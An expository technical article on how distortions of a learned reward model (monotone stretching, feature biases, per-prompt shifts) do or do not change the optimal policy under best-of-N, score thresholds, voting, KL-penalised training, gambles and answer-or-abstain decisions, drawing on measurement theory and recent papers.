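# Which distortions of a learned reward change the optimal policy

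## Reward models, policies and scales of measurement

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to a reply or an action. Developers use these scores in place of human judgement when they train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody can write a formula for a good poem or a tactful refusal, but people can usually say which of two poems they prefer, and a program can learn from many such choices to score poems that nobody has read. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce replies that score highly.

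A learned reward is always wrong to some degree. The true reward is the one that correctly represents what the people concerned want, and people can rarely observe it outside artificial experiments. A distortion is any systematic difference between the learned reward and the true reward. Some distortions are harmless because the best way to act under the learned reward is also the best under the true one. Others make a worse course of action optimal under the learned reward. Whether a distortion does harm depends on the form of the error and, less obviously, on what the reward is used for.

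### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons in which an annotator reads a prompt and two replies, then marks the better reply. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard construction. A small layer added to a language model turns its final internal state into a single number, and the whole model is adjusted until the numbers fit the annotators' choices.

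To say what "fit" means, one needs a rule that connects scores with choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each reply i has a hidden strength p(i) greater than zero, and that a judge prefers i to j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). If we write each strength as the exponential of a score, p(i) = exp(r(i)), the rule becomes

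P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. The loss for a pair is about 0.13 if the model scored the chosen reply 2 points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scored the chosen reply 2 points below.

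The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so the constant can also differ between prompts without affecting the fit. A score of 3 for an answer about tax law and a score of 1 for a sonnet therefore do not show that the tax answer is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that the absolute value of such a score has no probabilistic meaning on its own.

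If annotators prefer one reply to another 73 times in a hundred, the formula converts that frequency into a score gap of 1. If they prefer it every time, the training loss keeps falling as the model pushes the two scores apart, so the final gap depends on such things as when training stopped. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, distinguish ordinal information, which is the order of the options, from cardinal information, which also includes the relative size of the gaps between them. Perfectly consistent comparisons contain only ordinal information, while comparisons with logistic noise contain both, so a judge who sometimes errs tells us more than one who never does. But if the errors don't follow the assumed logistic curve, the fitted scores may get the order right and the gaps wrong.

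One remedy, used in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), is to have annotators mark both which reply they prefer and how much better it is. The learned difference in reward then has to match the strength of the preference as well as its direction.

### From scores to a policy

A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing a reply or action in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns probabilities to the possible replies to each prompt. An optimal policy is one that scores highest on a stated objective among the policies allowed.

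The simplest way to put a reward model to work leaves the language model alone. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N replies to a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling goes a step further and trains the language model to imitate the replies that came out on top. Reinforcement learning changes the language model directly, so that replies with high scores become more probable. The usual objective, as Lambert gives it, is

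average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model).

The reference model is the language model from which this training starts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference model to raise its score. In the standard version, each episode has one step: a prompt, a reply and a score. An agent that acts many times in a row receives rewards along the way and adds them up.

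Best-of-N depends only on which score is largest, whereas the reinforcement-learning objective averages the scores and subtracts another term. An error in the scores that is harmless in best-of-N can therefore do damage in reinforcement learning. Psychologists and philosophers of science long ago developed a way to state exactly when this happens.

### Scales and the changes they permit

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation can be measured. After seven years of debate the members still disagreed, mainly because they could not agree on what measurement is. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how the numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

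| Scale | Permitted changes | Example | A statement that survives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing change | Hardness of minerals | Quartz is harder than calcite |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, then add a constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | It warmed twice as much on Monday as on Tuesday |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Length in inches or feet | This road is twice as long as that one |

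The change that an interval scale permits is a positive affine change: one positive multiplier for all the scores, and one added constant. Going down the table, each scale permits fewer changes and supports more statements. (Stevens also has a nominal scale, on which numbers serve only as labels, like those on football shirts.)

The representational theory of measurement gave this classification a firmer basis. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, divide measurement into two problems. The first is to show that the numbers reflect some structure in the things measured, as when heavier objects always receive larger numbers. The second is to find how any two sets of numbers that reflect the structure equally well relate to each other, which determines the type of scale. A list of numbers is therefore not enough to identify the type of scale. The list 0, 0.6, 1 may be ordinal,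 interval or something else, depending on what the numbers represent. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, complains that people evaluating AI systems rarely consider this theory, and calls for a version made for AI.

A numerical statement is meaningful on a scale only if every permitted change of the scale preserves the statement's truth value. Suppes and Zinnes illustrate this test with temperature. If the maximum was 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and 110 today, the ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the same maxima are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. The statement "Today's maximum was 1.10 times yesterday's" is therefore not meaningful unless the temperature scale is specified. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same on both scales. If the maxima on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is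 0.95 times the second in either Fahrenheit or Celsius.

Suppes and Zinnes also apply their theory to Bradley-Terry scores. Such scores exist only if, for every three items, the odds of choosing a over b times the odds of choosing b over c equal the odds of choosing a over c. For example, if judges prefer a to b by two to one and b to c by three to one, they must prefer a to c by six to one. When this condition holds, the scores in the logistic form above are unique up to an added constant. Doubling them would change the predictions, turning a predicted 73 per cent into 88. The scores can't be rescaled because the steepness of the logistic curve is fixed in advance. If the steepness of the annotators' own curve is unknown, the data determine the true reward only up to a positive affine change, because a steep curve with small differences in reward predicts the same choices as a shallow curve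 with large ones.

The same reasoning applies to the uses of a reward. For a given use, the changes to the reward that leave the optimal policy unchanged form the optimal policy's invariance class, and a use with a larger class tolerates more errors. Skalse and colleagues state the condition for safe learning in these terms. A learning algorithm may end up with any reward that fits the data as well as the true one, so all such rewards must lead to the same result in the intended use. Data that give only an ordering are enough for a use that needs only the order, but generally not for choices between gambles, where, by a classical theorem about utilities, only positive affine changes are harmless in every case.

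### Stretching the scale and reordering the replies

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies. A is useless, B is decent and C is excellent, with true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. A reward model returns 0, 0.36 and 1, the squares of the true rewards.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Squared reward | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |

Both rewards rank the replies in the same order, so C is the best reply under either, but squaring changes the spacing. B is closer to C than to A under the true reward, and closer to A under the squared reward. The statement "B scores above the midpoint between A and C" is therefore true in the first row and false in the second, so it is not meaningful on an ordinal scale. Its truth does not change under any positive affine change. For example, multiplying the true rewards by 10 and adding 3 gives 3, 9 and 13, and B is still above the midpoint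 of 8. Stevens had this contrast in mind when he remarked that a scale that still serves its purpose after its values are squared "is not even an interval scale".

Squaring is a monotone distortion here: a strictly increasing change of the score, which keeps every ranking and may change every gap. (It has this property only because no reward in the example is negative. As Suppes and Zinnes point out, −5 is less than 4, but 25 is more than 16.)

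Monotone distortions can arise even when nobody makes a mistake. Many developers now score replies against a rubric, a list of criteria that a reply either meets or fails. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) proves that, under a standard model from educational testing, the expected number of points rises strictly with the quality of the reply, so expected points rank replies in the correct order. But a rubric has a maximum score, and near that maximum a further improvement in quality can add very few points, even if it matters a lot to the reader.

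The other kind of error is a feature bias, in which the score responds to something besides the true reward. Suppose B is much longer than the other two replies, and the reward model adds 0.5 for length. The scores are now 0, 1.1 and 1, so the decent reply, B, beats the excellent one, C. No strictly increasing change of the true reward could have produced this result, because it would have kept C above B. Rescaling the scores can't correct the error either, whereas someone who knew that the model squares its rewards could recover them by taking square roots. With a bonus of 0.3, B would have scored 0.9 and C would have stayed in front. Feature biases can therefore reorder the replies but don't always, and they do so most easily when the replies are close in quality. They are a real concern because reward models appear to inherit idiosyncratic biases from the language models they are built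 on, according to *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025).

Actual instruments often both stretch a scale and reorder what it measures. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate 5,990 social media comments on a ten-item questionnaire about hate speech, then compared a scale built from these ratings with one built from human ratings. The two scales put the comments in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, where 1 would mean an identical order. The mild items on the questionnaire, such as disrespect and insult, lay about as far apart on both scales, but the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide lay much further apart on the language models' scale. The difference is mostly stretching, concentrated at the severe end, but two of the items also changed places and the order of the comments did not match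 perfectly. The study covered raters of comments, not reward models, but there is no apparent reason to expect reward models to stretch a scale without also reordering it.

A distortion can also differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model might compress the rewards of answers to mathematical questions and stretch those of poems, or reward length only where the prompt invites an essay. Even adding a constant, which is harmless on a single prompt, can do harm if the constant varies between prompts. In an example from Lambert, there are five prompts with four replies each, and a developer wants five replies to train on. The best replies to the five prompts score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the best reply to each prompt gives one reply from every prompt, while taking the five highest scores overall gives two replies from the third prompt and none from the fifth. If 0.3 is added to all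 four scores on the fifth prompt, the Bradley-Terry training loss doesn't change. The first method still selects the same replies, but the second now takes two from the fifth prompt and none from the first.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Proofs can establish an invariance class exactly for every reward that meets their assumptions, but those assumptions are strong. Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data and annotators who err exactly as the learning algorithm expects, and they say that real annotators are unlikely to do so. Such proofs also do not show how common a distortion is or how much harm it does. A change that falls outside the class for some use alters the optimal policy in at least one case, but may leave the policy unchanged in many others.

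Studies of human judgement can test whether people's choices contain usable information about strength of preference, for instance by checking whether the choices satisfy the condition on the odds of three items. There is reason to doubt that they do, since Lambert notes that measured preferences may not be transitive (people may prefer a to b and b to c but not a to c) and that the way a screen displays the options influences the choice. Such studies examine the data used to train a reward model, so they cannot show what the model learns from it.

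That requires an audit, which compares a finished reward model's scores with recorded preferences. The common statistic is the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, calculates that 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate this share to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. But no number of pairs would distinguish the true rewards 0, 0.6 and 1 from their squares, because both put every pair in the right order. Li therefore also considers the margin, the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies, which reflects the strength of the preference. The average margin can still mislead, because over the three pairs formed from A, B and C it is two thirds for both the true rewards and their squares. To detect the squaring, an audit has to check each gap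 separately against some independent evidence of how large it should be.

In training experiments, the experimenter trains a language model on a distorted reward and observes the resulting policy, which also depends on the limited data, the imperfect optimiser and the model's prior behaviour. The result applies primarily to that model and those settings, and because the true reward is unavailable, the experimenter must rely on a substitute for it. Experiments can nevertheless correct the theory on one important point, how much a distortion harms the policy. Stevens conceded that psychologists who compute averages on ordinal scales break the rules but often get fruitful results. Some uses of reward models may also work despite breaking the rules, but invariance classes cannot be used to identify which ones.

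## Uses of a reward model that depend only on its ranking

The simplest use of a reward model is to find the reply with the highest score. Let r be the score and let f be any strictly increasing function. Then r(a) > r(b) exactly when f(r(a)) > f(r(b)), so a reply that scores highest under r also scores highest under f(r). The proof compares only replies to the same prompt, so f can differ from one prompt to the next.

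The same holds for best-of-N. It draws the N replies without using the scores, so changing the scores can affect only which of those replies it picks. In every possible batch, the highest-scoring reply stays the same, and replies that tied before the change still tie after it. Each reply therefore has the same probability of reaching the user as before. In the earlier example, best-of-N does exactly as well with the squared rewards 0, 0.36 and 1 as with the true rewards 0, 0.6 and 1.

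Someone who can search all possible replies needs only the top place to be right, so swapping the useless reply A and the decent reply B in the ranking does no harm. In best-of-N, a batch may contain A and B but not the excellent reply C, and the swap then makes best-of-N pick A instead of B. For N of 2 or more, the invariance class of best-of-N therefore consists of exactly the changes that preserve the whole order of the replies to each prompt.

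The invariance also limits what a developer can repair by recalibrating scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that passing scores through an increasing function can correct their general level but can't improve the choice between replies to one prompt. Recalibration might alter that choice only when scores tie. Ties were common in that paper's data, at 67 per cent, but breaking them at random brings no systematic gain.

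### Order consistency

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, concluded that Bradley-Terry training aims at more than developers need. It tries to get the probability of every preference right, whereas finding good replies requires only the right order. They call a reward model order consistent if, for any two prompt-reply pairs with true rewards r₁ and r₂ and learned rewards r̂₁ and r̂₂,

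(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0.

These uses require only that the learned reward be a strictly increasing function of the true one, so simpler training methods will do. Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier that takes one reply at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. They compared this classifier with Bradley-Terry training in more than 12,000 runs and recommend it as a more flexible alternative.

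The argument holds only for certain uses. Sun and colleagues name optimisation by sampling, which includes best-of-N, and contextual bandits, in which an agent sees a situation, acts once and receives a reward. They also assume that each reply has one fixed true reward. The argument does not cover actions with uncertain results or training with a KL penalty, because both depend on averages of the scores. However, order consistency is stricter than best-of-N requires, because the two pairs in the definition may come from different prompts, so a single increasing function has to fit all prompts.

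Ordinary data may not produce an order-consistent model, because annotators make mistakes and a model that reproduces their choices may still get the true order wrong. Sun and colleagues assume only that annotators become more accurate as the gap between the true rewards grows, which is much weaker than assuming the logistic curve. They prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the annotations also gets most of the true order right, but the guarantee is weak unless the annotators are very accurate. If a model agrees with 99.75 per cent of the annotations, and the annotators are right at least 97.4 per cent of the time on practically every pair, the theorem guarantees only that the model orders 75 per cent of pairs correctly. Two such annotators, judging independently, would agree on about 95 per cent of pairs. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that agreement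 between human raters is often below 77 per cent on the datasets it used. Order consistency is what best-of-N needs, but the proof gives little assurance that training on real annotations produces it.

### The calibrated reward

Balashankar and colleagues discard everything in the scores except the order. They replace a reply's score by its win rate against the reference model: the probability that a fresh reply from the reference model to the same prompt scores lower, with a tie counting as half a win. They call the result the calibrated reward. (Elsewhere, calibration usually means that the preference probabilities a reward model implies match the observed frequencies.)

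The calculation uses only comparisons of the form r(y) > r(z), and a strictly increasing change alters none of them. Monotone distortion therefore can't affect the calibrated reward, even if each prompt has its own distortion. In the example with three replies, the true rewards and their squares give identical results:

| Probabilities of A, B and C under the reference model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
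| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The method also discards information about how much better one reply is than another. In the table, B is closer to C in the first row and closer to A in the second, although the replies and their true rewards are the same in both, because the gaps now reflect how often the reference model produces each reply. The method also removes differences between prompts in how widely rewards vary. If there are many possible replies and no ties, the calibrated rewards of the reference model's replies are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so a prompt whose replies range from helpful to dangerous gets the same spread as one whose replies differ only in punctuation.

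The conversion does not remove feature biases. With the earlier bonus of 0.5 for B's length, the calibrated rewards in the first row become 0.25, 0.85 and 0.60, and B still has the highest reward.

Some preference data lose the gaps between true rewards before training begins. To get a clear contrast, a developer may label the best of N replies as preferred and another reply as rejected. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves that the learned reward preserves the ranking of the true reward when the rejected reply is drawn independently. If the rejected reply is an ordinary draw from the same model, Bradley-Terry training leads to a score of (N − 1) log u plus a constant, where u is the reply's calibrated reward. The gaps between true rewards don't affect this score.

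Balashankar and colleagues use the calibrated reward in training with a KL penalty, where gaps do matter. Discarding the learned gaps lets them choose new ones to suit the way people will use the finished model. If users will see a single draw, the calibrated reward itself is the right choice for maximising the win rate under the penalty. If the system will apply best-of-4, they find that exp(10u) is close to the best choice. This function is steepest near u = 1, so training concentrates on the best replies, which best-of-4 is likely to keep. To defend against an attacker who tries a harmful request N times and keeps the worst reply ("worst-of-N"), they use −exp(−10u), which is steepest near u = 0.

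They tested the method on PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, and estimated each win rate from 100 reference replies per prompt. With that many replies, their error bound puts all the calibrated rewards on a prompt within 0.14 of their exact values with 95 per cent confidence. Compared with the best of the other training methods, the method raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3 per cent for helpful dialogue and up to 8 per cent for summaries, and the worst-of-N win rate for harmlessness by up to 5 per cent. With single draws, it did better on both dialogue tasks and about equally well on summaries.

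These are the largest gains, and the judge was a bigger PaLM-2 reward model that agreed with human preferences on 76 to 78 per cent of pairs. More importantly, a win rate records only that one reply beat another, not by how much, so the experiment couldn't have detected any harm from discarding the gaps between scores. Balashankar and colleagues also plotted the scores of 100 replies against their ranks for each of ten prompts, and found curves that departed from a straight line by different amounts. The spacing of scores therefore varies from prompt to prompt, which they describe as miscalibration, but true rewards need not be evenly spaced either, so a bent curve isn't necessarily an error.

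### Where order stops being enough

Suppose a system shows a reply only if it scores at least 0.5. Reply B passes under the true reward, where it scores 0.6, but fails under the squared reward, where it scores 0.36. A fixed cut-off is also stricter on some prompts than on others. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) found that the median score from one reward model varied widely across 100 prompts, and they rejected fixed cut-offs for that reason.

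A percentile cut-off within each prompt avoids the problem, because whether a reply is in the top 1 per cent for its prompt depends only on the ranking. However, a high percentile does not mean that a reply is good, since one reply to a medical question will rank first even if all of them are dangerous.

Votes weighted by score also depend on the gaps. In mathematics, many replies end in the same answer, and a system can add up the scores behind each answer. Let one reply with a score of 1 support the answer 12, and let two replies with scores of 0.6 support the answer 15. The answer 15 wins by 1.2 to 1. With squared scores it loses by 0.72 to 1. (Accurate scores don't make this a good method in every case: *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that weighted voting can fall short of the best result however many replies the system draws, even with an exact reward.)

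*VisConf* (2026) weights each vote by rank instead. The reply ranked r-th of N gets the weight (N − r)/(N − 1), and tied replies share their average rank. Applying an increasing function to the scores doesn't affect the vote, but the other replies in the batch can, because the gaps between weights depend on how many bad replies are present. In the example, the answer 12 now wins by 1 to 0.5. Adding two worthless replies with other answers raises the weights behind 15 to 0.625 each, so 15 wins by 1.25 to 1.

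Keeping the highest-scoring responses from a pool of many prompts selects the same responses if one increasing function is applied to all the scores. The selection can change if each prompt has its own increasing function, as in Lambert's example. Comparisons across prompts therefore require the stricter form of order consistency, in which one function applies to all prompts.

The number of draws may depend on the scores too. A rule that weighs the expected gain in score against the time or compute of another draw needs the gaps between scores, while a rule that stops at the first reply above a chosen percentile needs only their ranking. Stopping at the percentile t takes 1/(1 − t) draws on average and yields an average percentile of (1 + t)/2. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses this kind of rule to calculate that a system able to stop after any draw matches the average percentile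 of best-of-32 with 16.5 draws. The calculation assumes that the percentiles are known, but in practice they have to be estimated from the draws. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the 99th percentile for each prompt as they draw, and they matched the reward of best-of-N with 15 to 35 per cent fewer draws. But they use the Bradley-Terry formula to judge how close a reply comes to that benchmark, so their method is unaffected by adding a constant to all the scores on a prompt but is affected by stretching the scale.

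| Use of the scores | One increasing change for all prompts | A different increasing change for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring reply, best-of-N | Safe | Safe |
| Percentile cut-off within a prompt | Safe | Safe |
| Votes weighted by rank | Safe | Safe |
| Highest scores pooled over prompts | Safe | Unsafe |
| Fixed score cut-off | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Votes weighted by score | Unsafe | Unsafe |
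| Stopping when the expected gain in score is too small | Unsafe | Unsafe |

### Best-of-N when the ranking is imperfect

Real reward models get part of the order wrong, and best-of-N is sensitive to where the mistakes lie. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, convert scores to percentiles within a prompt. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of replies whose score lies at the percentile u, written as a fraction. The average true reward of the reply that best-of-N selects is then

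V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

The factor N u^(N−1) puts more weight near u = 1 as N grows. At N = 64, about half of the weight lies above the 99th percentile. Gui and colleagues prove that V can fall as N increases only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that replies with higher scores are on average worse. A reward model can therefore make many mistakes and still be safe at every N, provided Q never falls. But a model that errs only in the top thousandth will seem safe until N approaches a thousand.

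Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat questions with right and wrong answers as a contest between the highest-scoring correct reply and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one draw to two helps exactly when a correct reply beats an incorrect one more than half the time. At large N only the extreme scores count. Suppose that both groups of scores follow normal distributions, that correct replies have the higher mean, and that incorrect replies have the larger standard deviation. Best-of-N then improves at first but eventually almost always picks a wrong answer. The incorrect replies catch up at roughly

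N* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Suppose correct replies score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, and the scores of correct replies have a standard deviation of 1. If the scores of incorrect replies have a standard deviation of 1.5, the reward model ranks 71 per cent of correct-incorrect pairs correctly and N* is about 7. If their standard deviation is 1.25, it ranks 73 per cent correctly and N* is about 3,000. The two models therefore have nearly the same pairwise accuracy, the usual measure, despite very different values of N*.

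Failures of this kind seem less common in practice than the theory allows. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 replies per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of replies was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as their special measure of the top replies at predicting where limiting N would help. However, a pool of 32 replies can't reveal failures at an N of several hundred.

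Whether best-of-N is a good method at all depends on the standard of success. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, judge it by expected true reward and measure the reward model's error by ε, the root of the average squared difference between learned and true reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

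C/N + √N × ε,

where C is larger if the comparison policy favours replies that the reference model rarely produces. More draws make it likelier that the batch contains a good reply, and also likelier that it contains a bad one with an inflated score. With the best N, the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), and they show that in some cases best-of-N can do no better. The best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01 that is a difference between about 0.046 and 0.01. Best-of-N does match the best possible rate if no reply is very much likelier under the comparison policy than under the reference model.

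Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach the opposite conclusion because they judge the selected reply by its win rate. They also measure the reward model's error by how often it misorders two replies from the reference model, and no increasing transformation of the reward can change that frequency. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

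Both results are correct, and rare but very valuable replies explain much of the difference between them. Suppose one reply in a thousand is worth a hundred times as much as any other. A method that misses it and returns a reply at the 99th percentile loses about one percentage point of win rate but nearly all of the achievable reward. The difference also depends on how error is measured. A reward model that squares the true rewards has a positive ε, so the bound of Huang and colleagues allows a loss that grows with N, even though best-of-N loses nothing. Their optimal method, InferenceTimePessimism, selects replies with probabilities that depend on the score values, so it is not immune to monotone distortion as best-of-N is.

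In both analyses, too large an N does harm. Sriraman and Block propose a remedy that uses only the ranking. It draws N replies and returns one at random from the top N/M. With M = 20 and N = 1,000, the system picks at random from the top 50. Their bound on the loss grows with M but not with N, so extra draws no longer increase the risk.

The case for win rate is that comparisons are often the only data available. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate is the only kind of evaluation grounded in preference data alone, and that average reward corresponds to a form of win rate only under the Bradley-Terry assumption. Sriraman and Block doubt that a true numerical reward exists when people observe only comparisons. That goes too far if the annotators' error rate depends in a known way on the difference in reward between two replies, because how often they prefer one reply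 then gives information about the size of that difference. When replies are simply right or wrong, win rate and average reward coincide, so the dispute disappears. On other tasks, win rate has its own weaknesses. It averages percentiles, so a policy that returns the best reply half the time and the worst reply half the time ties with one that always returns the median reply, whatever those replies are worth.

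## Choices between gambles, and attitudes to risk

Best-of-N compares replies that already exist, but an agent often has to act before it can know the result. A correct ranking of the results is then not enough. The outcomes A, B and C again have true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. One action always leads to B, so its expected reward (the average weighted by probability) is 0.6. Another leads to A or C with equal probability, so its expected reward is 0.5, and the first action is better. Squaring the rewards keeps the outcomes in the same order, but it lowers the first action's expected reward to 0.36 and leaves the gamble's at 0.5, so the gamble becomes the better choice.

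### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It isn't obvious that the average is the right way to compare lotteries. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived this rule from four conditions on a person's preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out:

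- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: if M is at least as good as L, and N at least as good as M, then N is at least as good as L.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance p of B is at least as good as the same chance of A, provided that both lotteries lead to the same thing otherwise.

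The theorem states that a person's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation.

Continuity is a stronger assumption than it seems, because it implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. Many people deny this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note.

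Continuity also shows where the numbers come from. Set the utility of A at 0 and that of C at 1, and vary the chance of C until the person is indifferent between the mixture and B. If that happens at 60 per cent, the utility of B must be 0.6, because that is the expected utility of the mixture. Any other utility function v for the same preferences must satisfy

v(B) = 0.4 × v(A) + 0.6 × v(C) = v(A) + (v(C) − v(A)) × 0.6.

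Choosing v(A) and v(C) determines every other utility. Each new utility is the old one multiplied by the positive number v(C) − v(A), plus the constant v(A).

A change that is not affine moves some outcome relative to a worse one and a better one, and this always reverses some choice. Squaring moves B from 0.6 to 0.36 of the way up from A to C. The squared reward therefore picks the wrong action whenever the gamble's chance of C lies between 36 and 60 per cent, and the mistake costs up to 0.24 of true reward. Outside that range it does no harm. (The same result holds for lotteries over whole sequences of actions, if the utility is the total reward of the sequence.)

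The theorem covers every possible lottery, but if each action always carries the same probabilities, a reward can also be wrong in ways that average out. Suppose the learned reward for the risky action is 0.4 after the bad result and 0.6 after the good one, instead of 0 and 1. At even odds, its expected reward is still 0.5, so the sure outcome, at 0.6, is still preferred. But if the chance of the good result rises to 75 per cent, the gamble's true expected reward is 0.75, while its expected reward under the learned function is only 0.55, so the sure outcome is wrongly preferred. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward that only had to get the averages right can be wrong by any amount when the probabilities in use differ from those in training.

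### Curvature

Squaring is a convex distortion, meaning that its curve gets steeper towards the top. Under a convex distortion, the average of the distorted scores is never lower than the distorted score of the average, so the distortion favours gambles over sure outcomes. When a policy chooses between a gamble and a sure outcome, the only error this can cause is taking a gamble that the policy should refuse. A concave distortion, which flattens towards the top, has the opposite effect. Taking square roots raises B's score to 0.77, so the policy requires at least a 77 per cent chance of C when 60 per cent would be enough.

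The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that someone who maximises expected utility must have a concave utility function for money if they dislike risk in money, and a convex one if they like it. A nonlinear distortion of the reward therefore gives the policy a different attitude to risk from the one the true reward implies. A rubric that flattens near its maximum score distorts the reward concavely, so a policy trained on it would undervalue a good chance of an excellent result.

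Slight curvature can matter a great deal when the stakes vary widely. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that anyone who maximises expected utility, and who at every level of wealth would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. By the same reasoning, a reward model that is slightly too concave all along its scale could look accurate on pairs of similar outcomes and still produce absurd caution when the outcomes differ greatly.

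### When a policy faces lotteries

A chat model draws its replies at random, as in a lottery, but this randomness isn't needed to maximize expected reward if the result of each reply is known. The policy's expected reward is then the sum of π(y) × r(y) over all replies y, where π(y) is the probability of reply y. This average can't exceed the highest reward, and a policy that always gives the top reply reaches it. If the policy can choose freely on each prompt, it therefore stays optimal under any monotone distortion, because the top reply stays the same.

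When the user's situation is uncertain, a monotone distortion of the reward can change which answer ranks first if it acts on each outcome before averaging, but not if it acts on the average. For example, a user might ask which painkiller is safe to combine with a medicine without naming the medicine. A specific answer will be excellent for some users and useless for others, while a general answer is decent for all of them. Annotators who don't know the medicine judge each answer as a single gamble, so a monotone distortion of their judgement still ranks the better answer first. If the ratings come from users who know what they take, each rating is distorted before training averages them, and a convex distortion can put the specific answer first even if the general answer is better on average.

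Agents that use tools are often in the second position. A programming agent may choose between a patch that reliably improves a program a little and a rewrite that either fixes it completely or breaks it. If the score depends on the finished program, the difference in score between a slightly improved program and a fixed one determines how often the agent should attempt the rewrite.

The clearest case is a factual question that a model may answer or decline. Everyone ranks a right answer above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above a wrong answer. Suppose the rewards for these are 1, 0 and −c. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for giving it is p − c(1 − p), so the model should answer only if p exceeds c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1 and 90 per cent for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the model should answer whenever it has any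 chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating such thresholds in test instructions. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the common training rewards of 1, 0 and −1 set the threshold at 50 per cent by default.

In the same example, an affine change does no harm. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses rewards of 1 − τ for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −τ for a wrong one. At τ = 0.9 these are 0.1, 0 and −0.9. Multiplying them by 10 gives 1, 0 and −9, and under both schemes answering beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 90 per cent. A monotone distortion that raised −9 to −1 would lower this threshold to 50 per cent and encourage a lot of guessing.

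These thresholds describe the optimal policy, and trained models follow them only loosely. A model may misjudge its own chance of being right. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a single model given the penalty as an input responded to it weakly. In the same work, models trained separately for each penalty beat an external confidence threshold at high penalties. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a model trained with a fixed penalty generally has to be retrained or replaced to suit a different penalty for errors. So a mistake in the spacing of the training rewards is hard to correct later with an instruction.

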